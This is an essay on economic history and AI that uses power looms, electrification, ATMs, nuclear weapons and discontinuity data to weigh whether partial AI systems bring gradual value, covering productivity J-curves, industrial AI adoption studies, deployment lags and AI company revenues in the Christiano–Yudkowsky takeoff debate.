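After a holiday in 1784, Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built a power loom that took two men to operate. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, reports that Cartwright spent about £30,000 on improved designs and on a mill that he powered first with a bull and then with steam, but none of his looms made a profit.

The first profitable power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, was slower than a hand weaver. Allowing for stoppages, it made 35 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute, while a good hand weaver made 65. Allen gives three reasons why mill owners bought it anyway. They could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, whereas a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. They could hire women to run it for less than hand weavers earned. And a new dressing machine, which stiffened the threads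 with flour before weaving, allowed one weaver with an assistant to run two looms. Two looms made about 55,000 picks in a 13-hour day, compared with about 37,000 for a hand weaver in nine and a half hours.

Allen also worked out what a mill of 100 looms would have earned at the prices of 1800 to 1814. Investors at the time expected a return of 10 to 15 percent.

| Speed of the loom, in picks a minute | Yearly return, with a dressing machine |
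|---|---|
| 25 | Sales don't cover running costs |
| 30 | −11% |
| 36 | 10% |
| 38 | 15% |

This is a value threshold of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. Inventors gradually improved the loom for almost twenty years, and it was worth nothing to a mill owner until it reached about 36 picks a minute. But the threshold was far below human speed, and it depended on wages. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had earned no more than building laborers, a piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and a loom would have needed to make about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing. Looms did not reach that speed until 1822, so an 11 percent difference in the price of cloth could have delayed adoption of the power loom by nearly two decades.

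Hand weavers earned so much because machines had already taken over spinning. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, and there weren't enough weavers to use it. Automating spinning made weaving the bottleneck, which gave mill owners a reason to buy even poor weaving machines, much as Jones and Tonetti's model predicts.

Ireland provides a rough test of Allen's argument. Power looms could weave linen with only small changes, and by the 1840s they had put Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business. Linen manufacturers in Ulster could buy the same looms, but they still used hand weavers, who would work for a shilling a day. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

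Early power looms automated only part of a weaver's work. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) describes how the first ones raised and lowered the threads, threw the shuttle and wound up the finished cloth. Weavers still had to replace empty shuttles, mend broken threads and spot faults before they spoiled the cloth. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20 percent of the time. By 1902, an American weaver ran seven or eight looms and made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver had a century earlier. Bessen attributes much of this saving in labor to skills that weavers learned on the job, so the looms became more valuable partly because weavers got better at using them.

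Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that power looms automated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, but that the number of factory weaving jobs grew during the nineteenth century because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. This count leaves out people weaving at home, and factory jobs may have grown partly at their expense. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe several hundred thousand skilled hand weavers who lost their trade to a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers.

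Hand weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25 percent less by 1820, according to *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) from the Stone Center, a research group at MIT. The center attributes this reversal to the power loom. But according to Allen, only a small number of firms had installed power looms by 1820, so the end of the wartime boom probably contributed. Hand weavers outnumbered factory workers until 1833, thirty years after Horrocks's patent. In those years, some mill owners profited from the power loom while most weaving was still done by hand.

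*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) found that employment in the American textile, steel and car industries rose along with productivity for a century or more and then fell. Bessen attributes the change to demand. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, lower prices no longer increased sales much.

### Switchboards, cash machines and X-rays

Automatic telephone switching spread even more slowly than the power loom. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T, which ran most American telephone lines, began converting its exchanges in 1919 and didn't finish until 1978. An automatic exchange was useful without replacing every operator, because it could connect local calls while operators still handled long-distance ones. It also moved some of the work to callers, who now had to dial. Bessen notes that automated phone systems inside companies reduced the number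 of switchboard operators but increased the number of receptionists, who took over the part of the job that involved talking to people.

Cash machines took over two of a bank teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. American banks first installed them in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers at an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services and helping small businesses with problems the machines couldn't handle.

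The branch figures barely support economists' frequent use of tellers as proof that automation needn't reduce employment. With 13 tellers per branch and 43 percent more branches, there were about 7 percent fewer urban tellers than before. Bessen reports that the total number of teller jobs did not fall as cash machines spread. It has fallen since about 2010, as customers began to bank online and by phone. A banking app removes many of the reasons for visiting a branch, even though it does the teller's remaining tasks no better than a cash machine does. Electronic tolls similarly removed the need to hand money to a toll taker.

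Radiology shows that a machine's test results can be a poor guide to how soon it will replace workers. Bessen wrote in 2015 that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. The following year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans. Reading one kind of image is only part of the job, which also includes handling unusual cases and consulting with other doctors. The slow change in jobs doesn't show that the software has been worthless, since a hospital can still buy it to provide a second reading or to put urgent scans first.

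### Crossing the Atlantic and splitting the atom

Planes and nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky's view better. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, sixteen years after the first powered flight, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes this jump to range. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it could go only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster every year, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until they had enough range to cross, and then the record reflected all the speed they had gained since 1903.

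A plane with 95 percent of the range needed to cross an ocean was worse than useless for the crossing. But armies had paid for less capable planes because they had other uses, and that spending helped develop planes that could cross the Atlantic. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber from the First World War. Their record-breaking flight had less immediate value than its speed suggests. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it, and airlines didn't start regular passenger flights across the Atlantic until 1939.

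Long-range missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so a slow one could not cross an ocean. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots when the engines shut off, many times the speed of any 1950s plane. When the Soviet R-7 flew in 1957, the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. She points out that a careful observer could have predicted this, because rocket speeds had been rising faster than plane speeds for years.

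Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about half that of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons in 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons: the physics was new, a bomb was already worth a huge effort by the time scientists understood that it was possible, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. The American government also spent $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the project. A mill owner would have wanted some return from a weaker version along the way, but a government at war could pay for the whole program without one.

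Even with nuclear weapons, the jump was in power and not clearly in value for money. Grace's tentative estimates don't show that they produced a given explosion more cheaply than conventional weapons. They were valuable because a single plane could carry so much destructive power, and no weaker nuclear bomb offered a small part of that advantage.

### How often technologies jump

The examples so far were chosen because they are famous or instructive, so they are poor evidence of how common each pattern is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to count. It looked for technologies that might have improved suddenly, chose measures such as building height or ship speed, and extended each past trend to see how far ahead of it each new record was.

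For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800, the measure has risen by 100 years' worth of earlier progress in five years, so the researchers would record a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record clearly departed from it.

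They examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures

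About 32 percent of the trends had at least one such jump. This is many more than AI Impacts had confirmed in 2018, and Grace says jumps turned out to be more common than she had thought. But the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figure as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Jumps of this size produced about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

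*a prior for technological discontinuities* counts technologies instead of trends, and lists 12 out of 50 as having plausibly had a big jump. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rate of 8 percent. This isn't directly comparable to a rate based on trends, since one technology can have many trends, but together the two rates suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

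Neither count is much evidence of economic value. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. A sudden doubling therefore counts as a jump of about 700 years if the measure had been growing by 0.1 percent a year, but about ten years if it had been growing by 7 percent, even though a customer might value both doublings equally.

Some of the largest jumps were commercial failures. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its barrel wore out quickly. It was probably meant to frighten Parisians. A builder who doesn't mind the cost can greatly increase a single feature of a product,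 such as the size of a ship, and Grace found that jumps were several times as common in such features as in other measures.

In four cases the researchers tried to estimate value more closely by looking at costs: the price of books after the printing press, the cost of cleaning cotton after Eli Whitney's gin, the cost-effectiveness of nuclear explosives, and the full burden of treating syphilis after penicillin. They couldn't confirm a large jump in any of them. The data were poor in all four, but Christiano would expect this if people who care about a result have usually found other ways to get part of it. Penicillin, for instance, was hardly more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, though it was much less unpleasant to take.

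### What makes a weak version worth buying

A technology can make a sudden, large advance and still begin as a weak product. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. But a short message would have taken more than a week by sea, so the cable was much better from its first day for newspapers and merchants, who had short, urgent messages to send.

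Buyers usually accept a weak machine because of their own circumstances. Collieries had free fuel, and English mill owners had to pay hand weavers unusually high wages. In both cases, the machine only had to be better than the buyer's alternative. Sales to such buyers can also fund improvements. Horrocks's slow loom led to looms that made about 65 picks a minute within two decades and 200 by 1860, and much of that progress came from people already using and selling the looms.

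For a machine that does only part of a job to be useful, people also have to be able to do the rest without redoing the whole job. A weaver could mend a thread on one loom while the other kept running, and a bank customer whose request the cash machine couldn't handle could go to the counter. These failures were easy to notice and fix. But a pilot who ran out of fuel halfway across the Atlantic couldn't hand the rest of the journey to someone else.

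A weak version of a technology was useless when the intended use couldn't be divided. A plane that can fly only halfway across an ocean can't be used to cross it, and half a critical mass doesn't produce a smaller nuclear explosion. But the technology usually had other uses that a weaker version could serve. Planes and rockets both had customers for shorter journeys long before they crossed oceans. Of the cases here, only the bomb had no weaker form that its buyer could have used.

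Like steam engines and planes, AI has many possible uses, so weak systems will probably find buyers somewhere. The historical cases give less support to Christiano's stronger claim that a slightly worse version would have almost as big an impact. A colliery could use a Newcomen engine for decades with little effect outside the mine, and the power loom was on sale for thirty years before factory workers outnumbered hand weavers. However, these machines were much weaker than their successors, and Christiano's claim is about systems that come just before the strongest one.

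### The technologies nobody finished

The historical record mostly contains technologies that somebody finished. If inventors usually give up when early versions don't sell, then technologies without a useful early version will be rare in the record, even if they are common among the things people could have built. Allen thinks the power loom came close to having no useful early version. If hand weavers' wages had not been high, an inventor would have had to pay for years of further work on a loom that nobody would buy, and he concludes that the power loom might never have been developed.

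The size of this bias is unknown, but an invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose there are 100 possible technologies, and half of them have a useful early version. Inventors complete 80 percent of those, because early sales pay for the remaining work, but only 10 percent of the others. The record then contains 40 technologies that were useful early and 5 that weren't. A historian would conclude that 89 percent of technologies are useful early, when only 50 percent are.

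Whether this matters for AI depends on who pays for it. If AI developers can continue only as long as their current products sell, the historian's 89 percent is the right figure for an AI that gets finished, because one without useful early versions would probably be abandoned. If they have backers who will pay for years without sales, AI could be completed with or without useful early versions, and the right figure is closer to 50 percent. The Manhattan Project had such a backer, and so did the transatlantic telegraph, on a smaller scale. The businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable, supplied substantial money himself and kept raising more after the early failures had discouraged most other people.

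The successful cases also included failures that are easy to overlook. Most accounts of the power loom start with a machine that worked, not with the earlier ones on which Cartwright lost a fortune. Cartwright and Horrocks could both have truthfully told investors that their looms wove cloth by themselves. Investors would have had to calculate from speed, wages and hours which loom was worth buying.

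## Why returns on a new technology can lag its arrival

A new technology can work well from the day it is installed and still bring little return for years, because its buyers must first make other changes. Economists call spending on these changes complementary investment. It covers training, reorganization, data and new processes. "Valuable" here means raising productivity enough that the gain shows up in a firm's accounts or in national statistics. Some of the most useful technologies in history took decades to do that.

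### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) described how slowly industry adopted electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!), only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting in about 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. The motors' share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

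The delay had a lot to do with how people had built factories for steam. According to History News Network, one huge engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and its position determined how work moved through the building.

Some factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, says this produced almost no measurable gain. If power makes up 5 percent of a factory's costs and the motor cuts the power bill by a fifth, total costs fall by 1 percent. The shafts, belts, floors and workers stay the same.

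The larger gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-story buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes a sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labor.

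The main obstacle was therefore the building, and an owner with a sound steam-era factory would have had to replace it to get the full benefit of electricity. David wrote when economists were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was living about as many years after Edison's lamp as his readers were after the first microprocessor. The comparison is a good reason not to write off a technology after twenty years, but it gives little reason to expect every disappointing technology to recover, since historians study electrification because it succeeded.

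### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make such a delay look worse than it is. When a company trains its staff or redesigns its processes, it builds something of lasting value. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, they count the goods that the new skills and processes help to produce, but not the skills and processes themselves as inputs, so productivity seems to rise faster than it does. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after its shape on a graph.

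Suppose a company pays 100 people $100,000 a year each and sells $10 million of goods, with no other costs. In year one, 20 of them stop making goods and reorganize the company around an AI system. The new processes last for one year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, they just pay for themselves if they add $2.2 million to sales in year two.

| | Before | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|---|
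| Goods sold | $10 million | $8 million | $12.2 million |
| New processes built, at cost | None | $2 million | None |
| Labor used | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| New processes used up, with interest | None | None | $2.2 million |
| Measured productivity (goods divided by labor) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| Productivity with the processes counted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Measured productivity falls by 20 percent and then rises by more than half from that low, even though the company only breaks even on the project. A dip followed by a recovery is therefore weak evidence that a technology was worth adopting. If the new processes added $4 million instead of $2.2 million, measured productivity in year two would be 40 percent above its starting level, while true productivity would be about 15 percent above it.

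For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson derive the amount by which true productivity growth exceeds measured growth in a given year. For one type of capital, such as software, it is

(m − 1) × s × (gᵢ − gₖ).

Here m is the market value that each dollar of measured investment creates, s is that investment's share of output, gᵢ is the investment's growth rate and gₖ is the capital stock's growth rate. Suppose firms spend 1 percent of output on software, each dollar creates $10 of market value, software investment grows by 10 percent a year and the capital stock grows by 3 percent. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 0.63 percentage points a year. If growth in software investment later slows to 1 percent, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.18 points. The error therefore depends on whether firms are still speeding up their investment, and a technology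 that firms have bought at a steady pace for decades causes almost no error.

The study found that each dollar of past research and development spending was associated with two to three dollars of stock-market value, so the hidden assets were large. But the spending had grown so steadily that correcting for those assets hardly changed measured productivity.

Software and hardware were different, because investment in them took off in the 1990s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that by the start of 2017, true productivity was 18.2 percent above the official level once they counted the assets that went with software. For hardware, the gap was 4.4 percent. The journal version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), revised the totals and put the combined gap for software and hardware at 15.9 percent by the end of 2017.

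These estimates depend heavily on m. The researchers had no suitable data on individual firms' software and computers, so they assumed a value of $10 for each dollar invested, guided by an earlier study that found about $12 with a wide margin of error. The method also assumes share prices are right. If investors overvalue technology companies, or if those companies owe their profits to a lack of competition, the formula counts the excess as useful hidden assets.

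Hidden assets also don't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, the slowdown was 1.23 percentage points a year in the official figures and 1.68 in the corrected ones, because the correction added more to the earlier period. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also calculated that hidden investment in AI would have to be about $107 billion a year to account for the slower growth of American GDP since 2010. That was roughly three to four times companies' measured spending on AI in 2016. They thought that ratio was possible for 2017, but AI spending in earlier years was too small for hidden investment to explain the slower growth.

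### AI in American factories

National statistics can't show whether AI causes a dip inside the firms that adopt it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for one in manufacturing, using surveys they had helped the US Census Bureau design. The main survey covered 2021, before generative AI tools became widely available. Plant managers answered questions about technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots, and about AI in tasks such as quality control and maintenance. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample as about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8 percent used any AI.

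The researchers scored each plant on how widely it used AI. They then estimated in three ways how productivity changed when that score rose by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between plants.

| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, adjusted for other characteristics | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
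| Plants whose use of AI depended on having AI expertise | About 44% lower |

The result of the first comparison depends on what the researchers adjusted for. With few adjustments, plants that used more AI produced more. The relationship became clearly negative only after the researchers also adjusted for the plants' size, management, technology and equipment. The second comparison avoids much of this problem by following the same firms over time.

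The third comparison is meant to get closer to cause and effect. It uses whether managers reported that a lack of AI expertise had held their plant back. The researchers assumed that this difference affected productivity only by changing how likely a plant was to adopt AI, which let them isolate plants that adopted it because they happened to have the expertise. These plants made up about 3 percent of the sample and were less digitized than average, so they were probably badly prepared. The same method implies that AI cost a plant about $11 million in profit, roughly the whole profit of an average plant. McElheran and her co-authors don't treat the 44 percent loss as typical, and the two smaller estimates are a better guide to what most adopters experienced.

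Unlike the invented company, whose losses existed only in the statistics, these factories seem to have suffered real disruption. Using the third method, the researchers found that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more industrial robots and employ fewer people.

Older plants did worst, and those at least 25 years old accounted for most of the loss. About half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff and making sure they knew the production targets. Younger plants had fewer established routines to disrupt. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play," and she thought established firms found the change especially hard.

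Many adopters recovered from their early losses. Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker than other firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over those four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less at the start than others, but firms with a cost-cutting strategy did not.

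The recovery figures leave out firms that closed. Suppose AI causes 5 extra closures among every 100 adopters and the other 95 each grow by 4 percent. A study of the survivors would find a 4 percent gain, although the group's total output has fallen by about 1 percent. The surveys also didn't record the year each plant adopted AI, so nobody can tell from them how long the dip lasted.

The losses may also look too large because one plant's experiments with AI could help the firm's other plants. Within firms that used AI at some of their plants, the plants without it had about 40 percent higher output per worker, though this estimate comes from the same uncertain method as the 44 percent loss. A firm could therefore gain from AI even if the plant that installed it does worse.

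### Signs of a dip with generative AI

Generative AI could have a shorter productivity dip than industrial AI, since an office worker can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a production line. The best evidence so far comes from METR's two trials with software developers. AI slowed developers down in the first trial but seemed to speed up those who returned for the second.

A J-curve predicts this order, but developers also had much better tools in the second study. If practice caused the change, people with a year's experience should also do better with the old tools. If the tools caused it, beginners should have improved almost as much as experienced users. METR estimated a smaller gain for new participants, which fits the practice explanation slightly better, but the ranges for the two groups overlap almost entirely.

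The software company that He and colleagues studied offers some support for a lag, because its developers' gains may have grown with practice and the company had to change how it reviewed code. The GitHub study is harder to interpret because the small rise in releases could mean that much of the new software hasn't reached customers yet, or that reviewing and testing will keep limiting what developers can release. Testing the J-curve would require figures for what firms spent on reorganizing, which counts of commits and releases don't provide.

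### Whether better systems are quicker to deploy

The deployment lag is the time between when a system can do some work and when people widely use it for that work. A long lag weakens the case for early value if stronger systems arrive before firms finish installing weaker ones.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano answers that deployment time will shrink gradually as AI improves, which Yudkowsky disputes. Even if Christiano is right, change may not be gradual, because a later system that deploys faster can overtake an earlier one.

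Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. He expected laboratories to build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a company could use much like a new employee working from home. Weaker models need special software and redesigned processes before they are much use. If that integration takes longer than building the drop-in worker, firms will still be integrating the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrives, and the value of AI will jump.

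The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think technologies spread slowly at every level of capability because people and institutions change slowly. Yudkowsky, by contrast, puts much of the blame on law and bureaucracy, and expects long delays until an AI is powerful enough to get around both.

The table applies these four views to three AI systems, each better than the last. The first is available in year 0. All the numbers are invented.

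| View | Time between systems | Deployment time for each system | Years in which the three systems come into wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 4 years | 6, 3 and 0.5 years | 6, 7 and 8.5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2 years | 6, 3 and 0.5 years | 6, 5 and 4.5 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2 years | 6 years each | 6, 8 and 10 |
| Yudkowsky | 2 years | 10, 10 and 0 years | 10, 12 and 4 |

The first two rows have the same deployment times. In the first row, the systems come into use in order, and firms get some value from each. In the second, the best system is ready for wide use before either of its predecessors, so most firms would abandon the earlier projects. Systems come into use in order only if deployment time falls by less than the time between one system and the next. Christiano's claim about intermediate deployment times therefore supports gradual change only if AI progress is also slow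 relative to the fall in deployment times.

Aschenbrenner's jump becomes smaller if work on one system helps with the next. A company that has organized its records for a weak model can probably use them with a better one. Christiano made a similar point about upgrading cars already on the road. But software written to work around a particular model's mistakes may be useless with a newer model that doesn't make them.

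Narayanan and Kapoor's view is the strongest challenge to the idea of a drop-in worker. A remote employee needs access to confidential files, permission to spend money and a manager who is responsible for mistakes. A company might take years to arrange all this for an AI system, however capable. If so, the last system in the second row would take much longer than six months to deploy, and the jump would shrink or disappear. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that companies already give new employees these permissions, often within weeks, so they wouldn't have to invent a procedure.

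Their view partly agrees with Christiano's. If every system takes about the same time to deploy, the systems come into use in the order they were built, and the economy changes gradually. But that change could easily be too slow to double world output in four years. Slow diffusion would then rule out both a sudden jump and a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, at least while people remained in control of how they used AI.

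The manufacturing study suggests that the lag depends on the firm adopting AI as well as on the AI system. Young and old plants bought similar technology but had very different results. New firms that organize themselves around AI from the start could avoid much of the delay, although they would still need time to grow. For example, a firm that starts with 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year takes between five and six years to reach half.

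### How much of the delay is legal

Yudkowsky argued that governments already turn down enormous economic gains. He said that countries that cared about doubling GDP could open their borders and let people build houses. He regards both as effectively illegal in much of the world, and expects AI that builds houses to meet the same resistance. This is an argument against the view that countries would relax their rules once the gains from AI became large enough.

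In the manufacturing survey, about 43 percent of plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed the use of AI, and 28 percent said they had trouble finding a use for it. Twelve percent cited a lack of expertise at the plant, and 9 percent cited employees' attitudes. Only about 1 percent cited uncertainty about government regulations or industry standards.

Law was therefore a minor obstacle to the use of AI inside existing factories in 2021. That is some evidence for Christiano's claim that AI could improve factories, among other things, despite regulation elsewhere. It is weak evidence about products such as medicines and driverless cars, which need approval before sale. Also, managers who haven't found a use for AI have had no reason yet to ask whether the law allows it.

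Yudkowsky blamed slow adoption by companies as well as law, and the survey contains plenty of evidence of slow adoption. In his view, a long delay for any reason means that the most advanced AI will be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. If a company takes six years to install a model while newer ones are developed, it ends up using a six-year-old model, and its results are weak evidence of what the laboratories have by then.

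The laboratories' spending might be more informative. Christiano expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars using AI to automate AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that much growth would follow, but he accepted that the spending itself could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. Such sums would be easy to see in the companies' accounts but hard to detect in global growth.

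### Telling a delayed return from an absent one

During the dip, a delayed return is hard to tell from no return. McElheran and her co-authors mention Klarna, a Swedish firm that replaced many employees with AI chatbots and then had to rehire people because the quality was poor. The rehiring could mean that Klarna was still learning how to use the chatbots, or that the chatbots didn't work.

A delayed return has to come from something that firms are building in the meantime, so the first check is whether they are training people, cleaning up data and changing how they work. A company that only buys subscriptions and carries on as before has no hidden asset that could produce a return later. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also suggest looking at share prices, on the grounds that investors value hidden assets before they produce anything. Share prices would show whether investors expect a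 return, but those expectations can be wrong.

Researchers could also compare firms that use the same AI system today but adopted AI at different times. If complementary investment causes the delay, firms that began two years earlier should be getting more out of the current system than firms that have just started. Early adopters may have been better run all along, so researchers would have to compare each firm with its own earlier record. They would also have to include firms that gave up on AI or closed.

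New firms offer the best test of whether reorganization is causing the delay, because they have no old buildings to replace or routines to unlearn. If companies built around AI also fail to produce more with it, reorganization is probably not the reason. Similarly, delays caused by law should be short in industries where nobody needs approval. If returns are missing there too, the technology itself is more likely to be the problem.

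Waiting also raises the return a project needs. At 10 percent interest, a company that spends $2 million on reorganizing has to get back $2.2 million if the benefit arrives after one year, $3.2 million after five and $5.2 million after ten. Factory owners could wait for the benefits of electricity because a motor and a well-designed building remained useful for decades. A company that reorganizes around a partial AI system may have only a year or two before a better one replaces it. If the new processes also work with the next system, the return is only delayed, but if the company has to start again, it loses most of the $2 million.

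## What partial AI systems have earned and changed so far

The evidence that partial AI systems are valuable is strongest when "valuable" means only that a system is worth using. It is weaker for profit, weaker still for national output, and weakest for transformation. This is because someone who asks a chatbot to fix a letter finds out in a minute whether it helped, while a company that reorganizes around AI may wait years to learn whether the project was profitable.

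### Use by people and firms

OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than nine in ten of whom pay nothing. These users find ChatGPT worth their time, but we can't tell from their visits how much they would pay for it.

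The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That share counts a firm that drafts an occasional letter with AI the same as one that runs its customer service on it. Large companies have gone further, with more than half of the Fortune 500 each spending at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

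Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than first ones, because a customer who has used a system for a year has had time to discover its mistakes. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But customers can still be wrong about what they are getting. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and the managers who approve the bills may be no better at judging.

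*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an early workplace study, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant, and compared agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to suggest replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

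This job suited a weak system because an agent could read a suggestion in seconds and ignore a bad one. Later studies of programmers involved much stronger models but didn't find consistently larger gains. METR's results ranged from a 19 percent slowdown to an uncertain speedup, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found 30 percent more software releases. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model.

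### What OpenAI and Anthropic take in

For a developer, "valuable" means profitable to sell. The figure AI companies quote most often is their run rate, or annualized revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, it is much higher than the revenue of any actual year. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion. It expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 as a whole.

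The table lists the run rates that OpenAI's finance chief gave in January 2026 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), later figures for OpenAI, and Anthropic's reported revenue.

| Company and period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $2 billion run rate | Company statement |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion run rate | Company statement |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion run rate | Company statement |
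| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion run rate | Company statement |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion run rate | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion revenue | Calculated from its filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion revenue | Filing with regulators |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion revenue | Filing with regulators |

Anthropic's numbers are the most reliable, because they come from its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the 2025 total and the growth rate, which together imply the 2024 figure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is a pace of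 $68 billion a year. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

Leaked revenue figures have a mixed record. In August, Reuters cited a single source for an Anthropic run rate of over $65 billion, and the filing later showed revenue close to that pace. In late September, the figure circulating for OpenAI was $70 billion. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), a month after giving investors that number, OpenAI reported about $50 billion.

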